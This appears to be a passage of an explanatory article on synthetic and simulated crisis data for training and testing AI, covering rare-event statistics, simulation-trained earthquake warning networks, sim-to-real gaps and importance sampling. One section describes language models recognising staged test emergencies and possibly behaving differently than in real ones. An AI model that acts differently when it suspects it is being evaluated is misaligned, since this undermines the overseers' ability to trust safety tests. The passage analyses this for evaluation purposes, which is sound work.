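# Synthetic and simulated crisis data for training and testing AI systems

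## Why crises are scarce in data and what synthetic data is meant to add

Synthetic crisis data are artificial records of emergencies such as car crashes, floods, blackouts and market collapses. Engineers use them to train AI systems or to test how a system behaves before it faces a real emergency. Simulators produce some of these records by computing what happens next from stated rules, such as the laws of physics. Generative models, which are neural networks trained on real examples, produce others that resemble those examples.

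A learning system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit its examples, so it gets good at what those examples contain. It needs synthetic crisis data because real examples of crises are scarce. Most days bring no flood, and nearly every car journey ends without a crash. Gu, Zhang and Wang point out in *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, that methods that learn from data need plenty of it, and that events like the 1987 stock market crash, Hurricane Katrina or the Covid-19 pandemic are too rare to provide enough. Statisticians call these tail events because they fall in the tail, or improbable end, of a distribution, where a normal record holds few examples of them or none.

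### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a river gauge has kept daily records for 25 years, or 9,125 days, and a certain kind of flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day, independently of other days. The chance that no such flood occurs in that time is 0.9999^9,125, or about 40%. If none occurs, the gauge's records cannot show whether such a flood is rare or impossible.

Recording for longer helps slowly. A second 25 years lowers the chance of having no floods in the record to 16%, and lowering it to 5% takes about 82 years in total. Even then, the record would usually contain only a handful of floods. To collect a hundred, the gauge would need about a million days, or more than 2,700 years, during which the river, the climate and the town beside it would all have changed. Meanwhile, 9,999 of every 10,000 new entries would describe ordinary days, which the record already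 covers well.

A simulator can get through a million days much faster than a river can, but plain random simulation inherits the same trouble. In the basic procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, an engineer runs the simulator many times with conditions drawn at their natural frequencies, counts the failures and divides by the number of runs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the relative standard error of the result (its typical error as a fraction of the true probability) for a rare event:

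relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

Here N is the number of runs and p is the probability of failure. Solving for N gives N = 1 / (p × error²). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability of failure with an error of 10% therefore takes 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. At one second of computing per run, that would take a single machine more than three years.

N × p is the number of failures the engineer can expect to see, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Rarer failures just take more simulator runs to produce. A great strength of the method, which Beck and Zuev stress, is that its accuracy does not depend on how many variables the simulator has.

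Too few simulation runs can also give a misleading result. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes how the estimate is then usually exactly zero. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, 100,000 runs will produce no failures about nine times in ten, so an estimate of zero is little evidence of safety.

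The same arithmetic applies to road safety. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra uses the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. A fuller study, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimates that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take millions of miles and possibly billions.

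One company now has mileage of that order. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a statistically significant difference. It still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because they are so rare that the mileage is too small to support one.

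### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the many ordinary examples drown out the few that matter, which harms learning more than the shortage itself.

Their argument depends on how a neural network learns. At each small step of training, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each one, how the network's internal numbers should shift to improve its score. That shift is called the gradient, and the program adjusts the numbers along the average gradient of the batch. If the score measures how well the network avoids crashes, a car cruising along an empty road teaches it nothing, so the gradients from such moments cancel out on average. But the individual gradients are not zero, and they scatter in different directions, especially early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. If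 one moment in a million is dangerous, the batch average combines one useful gradient with every 999,999 scattered ones.

Liu and Feng quantify this by comparing two ways to estimate the right direction for updating a model. The first averages the gradients of all examples, while the second sets the gradients of examples that aren't safety-critical to zero before averaging. Both are correct on average, but if a fraction p of the examples is critical, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/p times that of the second. If one example in a million is critical, the first method takes about a million times as many examples to be equally accurate.

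Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity by order of magnitude, so that a one-in-a-million event has rarity 6. The growth is inversely proportional to the probability itself, which is still a serious problem. The proof relies on two assumptions, that ordinary examples cancel exactly and that their gradients are typically as large as the critical ones. Liu and Feng present both as idealizations that simplify the mathematics. Ordinary driving does teach a network about lanes and junctions, and the theorem applies only to the part of the goal that depends on rare events.

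Engineers have ways to handle imbalanced data, such as showing the network its scarce examples more often. According to Liu and Feng, these methods handle ratios up to about a thousand to one, but the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. A car that misreads an object in one video frame will often recover in the next, so the danger comes from misreading several frames in a row. Such runs are much rarer than single mistakes, which makes the problem even harder.

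Rarity also makes it harder to validate a finished system, which means showing that it is safe enough. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the argument, gives the example of a model of human drivers whose probabilities are off by 1 in 10,000. That model is excellent for most purposes, but if the event under study has a probability of 1 in a million, the error is a hundred times larger than the probability the engineer wants to measure.

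As a system gets safer, it has fewer accidents and near misses, so each improvement leaves less data for making the next one. In 2022 Liu and Feng described a "dilemma zone", in which self-driving cars are too unsafe to deploy widely, but only wide deployment could gather the data to make them safer. Waymo's record since then suggests that developers can get past this zone, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

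### What training needs and what testing needs

Engineers put synthetic crises to two uses, and a collection that serves one can be nearly worthless for the other.

Training data mainly needs variety that the learner can use. It should overstate how often emergencies happen, since its purpose is to show the system far more of them than it would meet in real life. Liu and Feng warn that training on crashes alone may not work, because the car would have only penalties to learn from and no rewards. They say it also has to see near misses, where a driver got out of trouble. They would cut the uneventful seconds before the danger, which carry no information about it. It seems likely that training can focus too heavily on danger, and that a car trained on little besides disasters would brake for shadows. Each simulated crisis must also unfold realistically. If simulated tires grip a wet road too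 well, the car learns a swerve that works only in the simulator.

Testing is meant to estimate how often an AI system will fail, which requires correct probabilities. Suppose a search program finds 500 situations in which a driverless car crashes. Engineers can use the list to decide what to repair, but they cannot calculate an accident rate from it, because the program searched for crashes instead of sampling situations as often as they occur in real driving. Liu and Feng raise this objection against most of the tools that search for failures. Testers can still sample rare cases more often than they occur and then weight each result to recover the true probability, a technique called importance sampling, but they need to know how often the cases occur to calculate the weights.

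A simulated crisis can be useful as an example even when its probability is unknown. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which ran north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They searched a weather model for small changes to the starting conditions that would turn the storm into the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012, and found some. The altered storm reached a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940; lower pressure means a stronger storm. Hakim and Agrawal list training data and emergency planning among the uses for such storms, and this one can serve both as it is, provided the model has the physics right (its grid was too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core). But the search does not measure how probable the storm is, and when they tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, none produced anything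 close. An insurer could not price the storm from these results.

### Gray swans, black swans and kinds of novelty

Hakim and Agrawal call their storm a gray swan, an extreme event that has not occurred but is plausible given present knowledge. A black swan is an extreme event that nobody knew was possible before it occurred. Many writers use the second term more loosely. Gu and colleagues, for instance, apply it to the financial crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2010, although people already knew by 2008 that markets could crash. The strict sense is more useful here because it separates events that an engineer can specify in advance from those that an engineer cannot. Knowledge also differs between groups, so an event that completely surprises a carmaker may be familiar to the people who run the electricity grid.

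Crises can differ from past data in more than one way, as traffic lights without power illustrate. In December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and signals went dark across the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Most drivers have come across a single dark signal, and Waymo designed its cars to treat one as a four-way stop.

A new value is a level of a known quantity beyond any previously recorded. In this outage, the quantity was the number of traffic signals dark at the same time. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement reproduced in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

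A new combination occurs when known causes happen together for the first time. In November 2026, as Campbell reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), a storm flooded streets in San Francisco and several Waymo cars could not get through. Another storm could flood the streets and cut the power as well. The fleet has experienced both conditions, but experience of each alone may mislead. For example, a car that pulls to the curb to clear a junction where the traffic lights are out could end up in the deepest water.

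A new mechanism is a cause that the model does not contain. During the blackout, Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human before they crossed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the jams. A simulator that handles one car at one dark junction, with a human helper who always replies promptly, could not produce this backlog at any setting because it has no queue. An engineer could run it for seven signals or for 7,000, and every simulated car would cross. The Stanford commentary adds that some robotaxis were blocking others on the streets, a problem that is hard to handle if one treats each car as independent.

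These labels describe a crisis relative to a particular model. If that simulator included a queue for the human helpers, the same Saturday would be only a new value. The example also shows why extrapolation is risky. From outside, the blackout looked like more of something familiar, until there were more requests than the helpers could answer and a cause that had never mattered became the main one.

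Any method for generating synthetic crises therefore needs a source of information about events that were never recorded. Gu and colleagues write that synthetic data can turn a scarcity of data into a sufficiency, which is true of the number of examples. A generative model trained on five floods can produce fifty thousand, but its only information comes from those five floods and its builders' assumptions. If it was trained on one of the two in five gauges with no recorded flood, it has only the assumptions. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any in their training data. A physical simulator has another source of information, because the same equations describe water in a record flood and a small one. Engineers can use those equations to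 simulate floods well above the highest recorded level, but the simulation won't include a levee breach unless someone has added the levee to the model.

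## Building crises in a simulator and checking them against real ones

Suppose engineers want to know how a driverless car copes when another car cuts in front of it. They begin with the simulator's rules, such as how quickly a car slows on dry asphalt and how long the driving software takes to react. Then they write a scenario template, a fixed type of situation with a few adjustable numbers, or derive one from the record of a real crash. In this case, the numbers are the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. The engineers choose a range for each number, say a gap of 5 to 40 meters and a speed difference of 0 to 15 meters per second, and the program draws a value from each range.

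One draw might place the other car 12 meters ahead, moving 8 meters per second slower. If the software takes half a second to react, the gap shrinks by 4 meters before the brakes engage. If the brakes then slow the software's car by 6 meters per second every second, the gap shrinks by another 8² / (2 × 6), or 5.3 meters, before the two speeds match. The cars end up 2.7 meters apart, and the simulator stores the run with the label "no crash". No one has to label the run by hand, because the simulator has already computed how it ended.

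The engineers' choices affect every run. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car only half as quickly, the car would need 14.7 meters and would hit the one in front. A simulator that applies the dry-road figure everywhere labels that encounter safe, however many times it runs. No draw will produce two cars cutting in at once either, because the template has only one.

### An earthquake model trained on simulations

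Earthquake warning is a good test of how useful simulated crises can be, because seismologists have trained models on them and then replayed recordings of real disasters. A warning system tries to send an alert before the strong shaking or the tsunami arrives. Many systems estimate the magnitude from the first seconds of the fastest waves. They tend to underestimate the largest earthquakes, because a great earthquake takes minutes to unfold and starts much like a smaller one, and because its violent motion can exceed what nearby seismometers record accurately. In 2011 Japan's system estimated the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake at 8.1, and the tsunami forecast was far too low. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an 8.1 releases less than a twentieth of the energy of a 9.0.

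Satellite-positioning stations accurately measure how far the ground has moved, however large the movement. But recordings of large earthquakes are scarce: even Chile, one of the most seismically active places on Earth, had only five of magnitude 7.5 or more in about a decade. Seismologists at the University of Oregon therefore simulated large Chilean earthquakes, and in 2021 they presented M-LARGE, a neural network that estimates the magnitude of such earthquakes while they are still happening.

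Their template was a rupture somewhere on the fault where an oceanic plate slides under South America. They took the shape of the fault from an existing model, about 3,000 kilometers long and 200 wide, and divided it into 3,075 triangles. For each simulated earthquake the program picked a magnitude between 7.2 and 9.4, then drew a length and a width for the broken area from formulas fitted to earthquakes around the world. The one for length in kilometers is:

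log₁₀(length) = −2.37 + 0.57 × magnitude + random variation

Under this formula, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake typically breaks about 575 kilometers of fault, though the random term makes some ruptures much shorter or longer. The program chose a random starting point, generated an irregular pattern of slip (how far the rock moves in each triangle) and set how the break would spread over time. It then used a model of the Earth's interior to calculate from the slip how 121 positioning stations would move, second by second.

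Real stations are noisy and sometimes fail, so the team added noise that statistically matched a year of real recordings and switched stations off at random, in some cases leaving only six. The label was the magnitude the earthquake had reached at each moment. M-LARGE receives the largest movement so far at each station and updates its estimate every five seconds.

Real earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, but the team spread its simulated ones evenly over the magnitude range. The training set therefore contains far more very large earthquakes than Chile will ever have. This suits training, but the set can't be used to estimate how often earthquakes occur.

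The developers simulated 36,800 ruptures and trained the network on 25,760 of them. The often-quoted figure of more than six million training cases counts each of those ruptures more than 200 times on average, with different noise and different stations missing each time. This variation teaches the network to cope with bad data, but it can learn how faults break only from the 25,760 ruptures and, ultimately, from the formulas used to generate them.

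### What the 99% measures

The developers tested M-LARGE on 8,192 cases made from ruptures that they had kept out of training. Its estimate was within 0.3 of the magnitude reached so far in 95% of cases after one minute and in 99% after two. They also ran G-FAST, an existing system that calculates magnitude from the largest ground movement with a simple formula, on the same cases. Its estimate was that close in 62% of cases after one minute and 78% after two. The comparison favored G-FAST in one respect, because the developers left out the cases in which it had too few usable stations to produce an estimate, which were more than 30% of cases at one minute.

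The test also favored M-LARGE because the test ruptures came from the same program as the training ruptures, so the 99% measures how well the network learned that program. G-FAST's formula comes from recordings of real earthquakes. When the developers compared their simulated ground movements with a formula of this kind, the two matched well for magnitudes 7.7 to 8.7 at about 100 kilometers from the source, but diverged above 9.0. In that range, G-FAST scores worse for disagreeing with the simulator, even if G-FAST is right. The developers attribute the mismatch to the formula, which treats an earthquake as a single point and is based on very few giant earthquakes. They may well be right, but with so few giant earthquakes recorded, there is little data that could confirm it.

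The simulator's limits also affect the score. M-LARGE often correctly predicts the final magnitude of the largest earthquakes before they have finished growing. Its developers suggest two reasons: some of these ruptures slip heavily at the start, and the simulated fault is too small to produce anything above magnitude 9.6, so an earthquake that has reached 9.2 can't grow much more. A network can use that limit to improve its predictions without having learned anything about real faults.

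Even within the simulation, M-LARGE depends heavily on where the stations are. In one simulated magnitude 8.7 rupture, it gave a good estimate when many nearby stations were working, but when almost all of them were missing, it failed until the signal reached stations farther away.

### Five real earthquakes

The team then replayed the recordings of five real Chilean earthquakes, none of which it had used for training. M-LARGE came within 0.3 of the final magnitude of the 2010 Maule earthquake, an 8.8, after 40 seconds, though no station had registered anything for the first 17. It took 20 seconds for the 8.1 at Iquique in 2014 and 60 seconds for the 8.3 at Illapel in 2015. Its estimates for a 7.7 aftershock at Iquique and the 7.6 Melinka earthquake of 2016 were slightly high after 30 seconds, but updates soon corrected them. G-FAST's final estimates were 0.3 too low for the aftershock and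 0.6 too high for Melinka.

If all five count as successes, they establish with 95% confidence only that M-LARGE's true success rate on large Chilean earthquakes is above about 55%. At a rate of 55%, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, assuming each outcome is independent of the others. Showing a rate of 99% with the same confidence would require 299 large earthquakes without a miss, which would take about 600 years at Chile's recent pace of about five a decade.

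The calculation also assumes that future earthquakes will resemble these five. Only Maule was above magnitude 8.5, and none reached 9.0, so there is little real-world evidence about the very large earthquakes the project was meant for.

Still, the bound probably understates the result, because it doesn't take into account why M-LARGE might succeed or fail. The network was trained only on simulated ruptures, and if those had been very unlike real ones, it would have been unlikely to get even two or three of the five right. The developers also searched their training set for the ruptures whose signals best matched the Maule recordings, and the five best matches all had similar magnitudes. They conclude that rarity stops being a problem for training once there are enough realistic simulations. That seems fair for a great earthquake that breaks a known fault in a familiar way, since only the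 value of a known quantity is new. They concede that an earthquake with a unique rupture could still be difficult.

In 2023 the developers extended M-LARGE from estimating magnitude to predicting shaking. They added 309,600 smaller ruptures and trained the network to estimate the location, length and width of the ruptured area. An existing formula then turns these estimates into a map of expected shaking. The median warning before light shaking was 40.5 seconds across 10,000 simulated earthquakes and 36 seconds across the five real ones, compared with 34 seconds for an earlier satellite-based system.

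The simulated and real figures are close, but the real tests revealed weaknesses. M-LARGE got the Melinka earthquake's location slightly wrong, in an area with few stations and noisy data. If that counts as a miss, M-LARGE succeeded in four of the five real tests, and the 95% lower bound on its success rate drops to about 34%. At Maule, some of the places with the most severe shaking would have had little or no warning, because they were close to the source and there were few stations nearby in 2010.

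### Other signals and other faults

*Instantaneous tracking of earthquake growth with elastogravity signals* (Licciardi, Bletery and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a much fainter signal. An earthquake moves so much rock that it slightly changes the gravity around it, and this change travels at the speed of light, ahead of every seismic wave. Scientists have recorded it only a few times, so the team simulated 500,000 earthquakes along the Japanese fault, added real noise from each station and trained a network called PEGSNet on the result. In simulated tests, PEGSNet tracked the growing magnitude of earthquakes above 8.6 to within 0.4 in more than 90% of cases, starting about 40 seconds after the earthquake began. Below about magnitude 8.3, noise usually hides the signal.

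When the team replayed the 2011 Tohoku recordings, PEGSNet's estimate passed magnitude 8 after 53 seconds, about 8 seconds sooner than the best satellite-based method. It was then about 0.3 too low for a while before reaching the correct final magnitude after about two minutes. As a control, the team replaced the recordings with noise but kept the seismic waves' arrival times at each station. The estimate then stayed at about 6.5, so the original estimate was based on the gravity signal rather than the arrival times.

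Licciardi and colleagues object that M-LARGE and similar methods require assumptions about how slip is distributed over a fault. PEGSNet instead treats the earthquake as a single point. This is also an assumption, but an earlier study of Tohoku had found that it made no noticeable difference to the gravity signal.

PEGSNet did less well in Chile. Scientists retrained it on 500,000 simulated Chilean earthquakes and replayed the Maule earthquake. It took 90 seconds to recognize an earthquake above magnitude 8.7, and its estimates below that level were unreliable. In simulated tests, its accuracy for the largest earthquakes was only a little above 60%. Much of the trouble came from the number and position of the stations, which more simulated training data cannot change. The prospects look better in Alaska. Bletery, Hourcade and colleagues (2026), in *The potential of prompt elasto-gravity signals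 and graph neural networks*, report that a successor that accounts for station layout can reliably estimate the size of earthquakes of magnitude 7.6 and above within two minutes. They are testing ways to build it into the tsunami warning systems of Alaska and Peru.

Replaying a past earthquake is a weaker test of a model when its training simulations were chosen after that earthquake happened. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous magnitude and slip distribution characterization from high-rate GNSS using deep learning*, trained a model on 18,000 simulated ruptures of faults on land. After 32 seconds, its magnitude estimates for the 2021 Maduo earthquake in China and the two large Turkish earthquakes of 2023 were generally within 0.15 of the correct values. But the team chose which faults to simulate after those earthquakes had happened. Anyone building such a system in advance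 would have to guess which faults to include, and the test doesn't show how the model would perform if they guessed wrong.

Great earthquakes are also so scarce that developers keep testing on the same ones. Maule was a test for both versions of M-LARGE and for PEGSNet. Tohoku was a test for PEGSNet and for the tsunami forecaster in *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (2026), which was trained on simulated earthquake sources. (At 2.5 minutes after the earthquake, that forecaster's stated uncertainty was still too small for its actual errors, even with the largest correction the study tried.) Successes on the same earthquake are not independent of each other. Developers also know the right answer from the start, so they can easily keep adjusting a model until it gives that answer, even without meaning to.

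Training on synthetic data can leave limited real recordings free for testing. In *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep learning*, Dybing, Melgar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on more than 700,000 synthetic signals and held back their real data for testing, including recordings of the Ridgecrest earthquakes in California. The detector identifies stations where an earthquake is visible above the noise, so that a system like G-FAST can ignore the others. It did this better than a simple filter based on signal strength.

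A new test became possible on July 29, 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Kamchatka in eastern Russia, but no replay with M-LARGE or PEGSNet seems to have appeared yet. One obstacle is that little public data from near the source was available at the time, as *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2026) notes. M-LARGE would also need retraining, since it works only with Chile's fault and stations. In *Moment Magnitude Estimation of the July 29, 2025, Kamchatka Earthquake*, Pupatenko, Safonov and Shestakov (2026) calculated a magnitude of 8.75, give or take 0.2, from ground-acceleration records, using an empirical formula rather than a simulation-trained network. PEGSNet may be the better candidate for a replay because the signal it uses is strongest a thousand kilometers or more from the source, and distant stations recorded Kamchatka well.

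### The same system in a second simulator

Testing on a second simulator can help show how much a score depends on the first. *Using ruptures from an earthquake cycle simulator to test geodetic early warning* (Solares-Colón, Melgar and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators for the fault off New Zealand's North Island. FakeQuakes, the program behind M-LARGE's training data, draws the size of a rupture and its pattern of slip from statistics of past earthquakes. RSQSim computes both from the physics of how stress builds up on a fault and friction gives way. In 30,000 simulated years, RSQSim produced 470 earthquakes between magnitudes 8.0 and 9.4 on this fault.

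The ground movements from RSQSim came closer to what formulas based on real earthquakes predict. With these movements as input, G-FAST, the system that M-LARGE had beaten in Chile, estimated the magnitude correctly in 90% of cases, compared with at most 86% in the Chilean simulations. The fault and the stations also differed, so the simulator may not be the reason for the better score.

The 90% figure is also partly circular. The team judged each simulator's realism by formulas that link ground movement to magnitude, and G-FAST estimates magnitude with a formula of the same kind. G-FAST is therefore bound to do well on earthquakes from a simulator that agrees with those formulas.

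The two simulators are also not fully independent. RSQSim assumes that a rupture spreads at a constant speed, which makes its slip timing useless for this purpose, so the team used the same timing rules as for FakeQuakes. If those rules are wrong, both sets of earthquakes have the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it. Solares-Colón and colleagues note that the statistical approach may still be better for testers who want a wider variety of earthquakes. A physical simulator produces only earthquakes that fit its friction laws, which makes them more consistent but can also mean fewer unexpected ones.

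### Whether simulated failures happen in the world

A tester who finds failures in a simulator needs to know whether the system would fail in the same situations in the real world. Engineers call the difference between a system's simulated and real-world behavior the sim-to-real gap. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same event in both settings.

The scientists who retrained PEGSNet for Chile simulated the gravity signal from a reconstruction of the real Maule rupture, combined it with 1,000 different stretches of real noise and gave the results to the network. Its estimates became accurate a little after 100 seconds, compared with about 90 seconds for the real recordings. The simulation reproduced the model's main weakness, the long delay before it detects anything, so a tester could have found it without a real earthquake.

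Repeating a simulated driverless-car test with a real car requires a test track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, then repeated a selection of them on a track in California with a real car and a dummy. Of the repeated cases, 62.5% of those unsafe in the simulator were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those safe in the simulator were also safe on the track.

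Trouble on the track was therefore about nine times as likely after an unsafe result in the simulator as after a safe one. This strongly supports using simulation to choose what to try on a track, where every run takes time and equipment. It is weaker evidence of safety, because about one "safe" case in fifteen went wrong, and a company with a large fleet is concerned with failures as rare as one in a million. The figures are a poor guide to current cars and simulators, since the study is six years old and covers one car and one type of encounter. The team also selected the cases deliberately, so the rates of agreement do not describe ordinary driving.

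Engineers can stage an encounter with a pedestrian on a test track, but not thousands of dark traffic signals and a crowd of stranded robotaxis all sending requests for help. For events on that scale, they can only compare the simulator with reality by replaying a real event afterward, as with the earthquakes. If the cause of an accident is missing from both the simulator and the track, their results can match perfectly even though both are wrong.

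### AI models that recognize a test

Unlike M-LARGE, a language model may be able to tell a test from a real emergency. Testers often describe an emergency to the model in text, give it simulated tools and watch what it does. If the model detects signs that the situation is staged, it may behave differently than it would in a real emergency.

Some models have stated this suspicion explicitly. Anthropic's system card for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes test runs in which the model said it thought it was being tested.

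Suppose testers stage 1,000 emergencies for such a model and it handles all of them well. If every run counts, the result shows with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 0.3% of such emergencies. But if the model raised the possibility of a test in 960 runs, it apparently took the emergency for real in only 40. Those 40 runs alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% at the same confidence level.

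This may be too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it always would. Testers can compare the runs with and without signs of suspicion, but only roughly, because the most contrived scenarios probably attract the most suspicion, so the two groups differ in other ways too. The 40 runs without such signs are not fully reliable either, because a model's written reasoning does not always show everything that shaped its answer, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

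Making a scenario more realistic removes some clues that it is a test, but the rarity of real emergencies is also a clue. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a test, half of all tests contain a certain emergency, and the same emergency occurs in one real session in a million. Staged emergencies then outnumber real ones by about 50 to 1. A model that had learned these rates could use them alone to infer that any such emergency has a 98% probability of being a test. Adding ordinary sessions to the test program would not change this, because the ratio depends only on the numbers of staged and real emergencies. Testers could bring the probability below one half only by staging fewer emergencies than occur in real sessions, but they turned to simulation because real emergencies are so rare.

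## Searching a simulator for rare failures and unrecorded extremes

M-LARGE's developers made giant earthquakes as common as they liked in their simulated data, because they needed examples rather than an estimate of how often such earthquakes occur. A tester who needs to estimate how often a rare event occurs has to correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. Many programs that search simulators for rare failures omit this correction.

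### Counting rare cases for less

Write p(x) for how often a scenario x occurs in the world (strictly, its probability density) and q(x) for how often the tester's program draws it. Each run that ends in failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs

If the program draws a certain near-collision 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each appearance counts for a thousandth, so its share of the total is correct. The average result of a run is the integral of (p/q) × q over all failing scenarios. The q cancels, leaving the integral of p, which is the failure probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that this works only if q is above zero wherever a failure could naturally occur. Weighting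 cannot correct for scenarios the program never draws.

Suppose a sensor's error follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails whenever the error exceeds 5. The probability of failure is 2.87 in 10 million. The formula for plain simulation gives about 350 million runs for an estimate of that probability with a 10% error.

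Now let the program draw errors from a bell curve of the same width centered on 5. About half of the draws are failures. Dividing the formula for the first curve by the formula for the second gives the weight of each:

weight = e^(12.5 − 5x)

An error of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure. An error of 6, which is much rarer in nature, counts as 0.025 millionths. With harmless draws counted as zero, the weights average 2.87 in 10 million, which is the true probability of failure. They vary a good deal from draw to draw, so the estimate is still noisy. The variance of a single draw's result is about 5.7 times the square of the true probability, so reducing the estimate's error to 10% takes about 570 draws (5.7 / 0.01), some 600,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

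In principle, the tester could do better still with a program that drew only failures, in proportion to their natural frequencies. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one draw would be enough to find it. But building that program requires already knowing the failure probability, so in practice the tester has to guess where the failures lie.

### How half the risk goes missing

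Suppose the system also fails when the error falls below −5. By symmetry, the failure probability doubles to 5.73 in 10 million. The tester doesn't know about this second kind of failure and keeps the program centered on 5. A draw below −5 would be at least 10 standard deviations from that center, which has a probability of about 8 in a trillion trillion, so none of the 570 draws will land there. The estimate comes out near 2.87 in 10 million, half the true figure, with a stated error of about 10%. A million draws would shrink the stated error to a quarter of one percent, but the estimate would still be about half the true figure.

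The mathematical guarantee still holds because the program could draw an error below −5, so the estimate is correct on average over endless repetitions. Such a draw would count as nearly 20 million billion failures, and that one overestimate would make up for all the underestimates. But the draw is too unlikely to expect in practice. To estimate the two-sided risk to within 10%, this program would need about 10^25 draws, while plain simulation would need 174 million. A tester could not see this problem from the program's own error figure.

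*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) notes that practitioners often use this figure, the variance within their sample, to judge whether they have drawn enough. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that when the simulator's workings are hidden, a tester can greatly underestimate the event's probability this way without knowing it. An earlier paper, *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997), constructs cases in which a standard method for choosing q gives a variance that grows as the event gets rarer, or is even infinite. In all of these cases, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

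A search can miss a route to failure that accounts for much of the risk. In theory, if one route is even slightly less likely than another, its share of the risk shrinks toward zero as failures become rarer, but this can happen slowly. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* gives the example of a system that fails at 4 standard deviations above the mean or 4.04 below it. With 1,000 draws centered on the upper threshold, the estimated failure probability is almost certain to be about 46% too low, because the draws miss failures at the lower threshold.

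The repair is easy once the tester knows about both kinds of failure, but discovering every kind is the hard part. Half of the draws come from a curve centered on 5 and half from one centered on −5, and q becomes the average of the two curves. Reaching an error of 10% then takes about 570 draws in total, no more than before. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) tests the same repair on an event with four equally likely routes. The estimate from a sampler aimed at one route settled at a quarter of the true probability, while the estimate from a mixture aimed at all four stayed within 2% of it.

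### Letting a program choose where to sample

The sensor example has one variable, but a simulated encounter between vehicles might have several at each time step and hundreds over the whole run. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* notes that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables, although a well-designed sampler can reduce that variance. Nobody can pick a good center for hundreds of variables by hand, so testers use a program to search for one.

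*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to search a simulator for rare failures. In the cross-entropy method, the program draws a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous few percent, shifts its sampling toward them and repeats. Multilevel splitting divides the path to a failure into stages. For a car, the stages might be coming within 10 meters of a pedestrian, then 5, then 2, and so on down to contact. The program estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next, always restarting from runs that got that far, and multiplies the results. If there are six stages with a one-in-ten chance each, the program can estimate the one-in-a-million chance of failure by measuring only the one-in-ten chances, which is easy.

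The program can also use a separate predictor of failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) tests AI agents by drawing scenarios at their natural frequencies but running each one only with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A scenario with a predicted failure chance of 1 in 100 has a 1 in 10 chance of running, and one with a predicted failure chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The square root is the most efficient choice when the predictions are right and an agent's behavior varies from run to run. It also offers some protection when the predictions are wrong, because scenarios that look safe are still sometimes tested.

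All of these methods can fail in the same way as the sampler centered on 5. If the first dangerous runs all come from one region, the program moves its search toward that region and away from any other dangerous regions.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish estimating the probability of failure from two easier tasks, finding any failure and finding the most likely one. Many searches don't try to estimate the probability.

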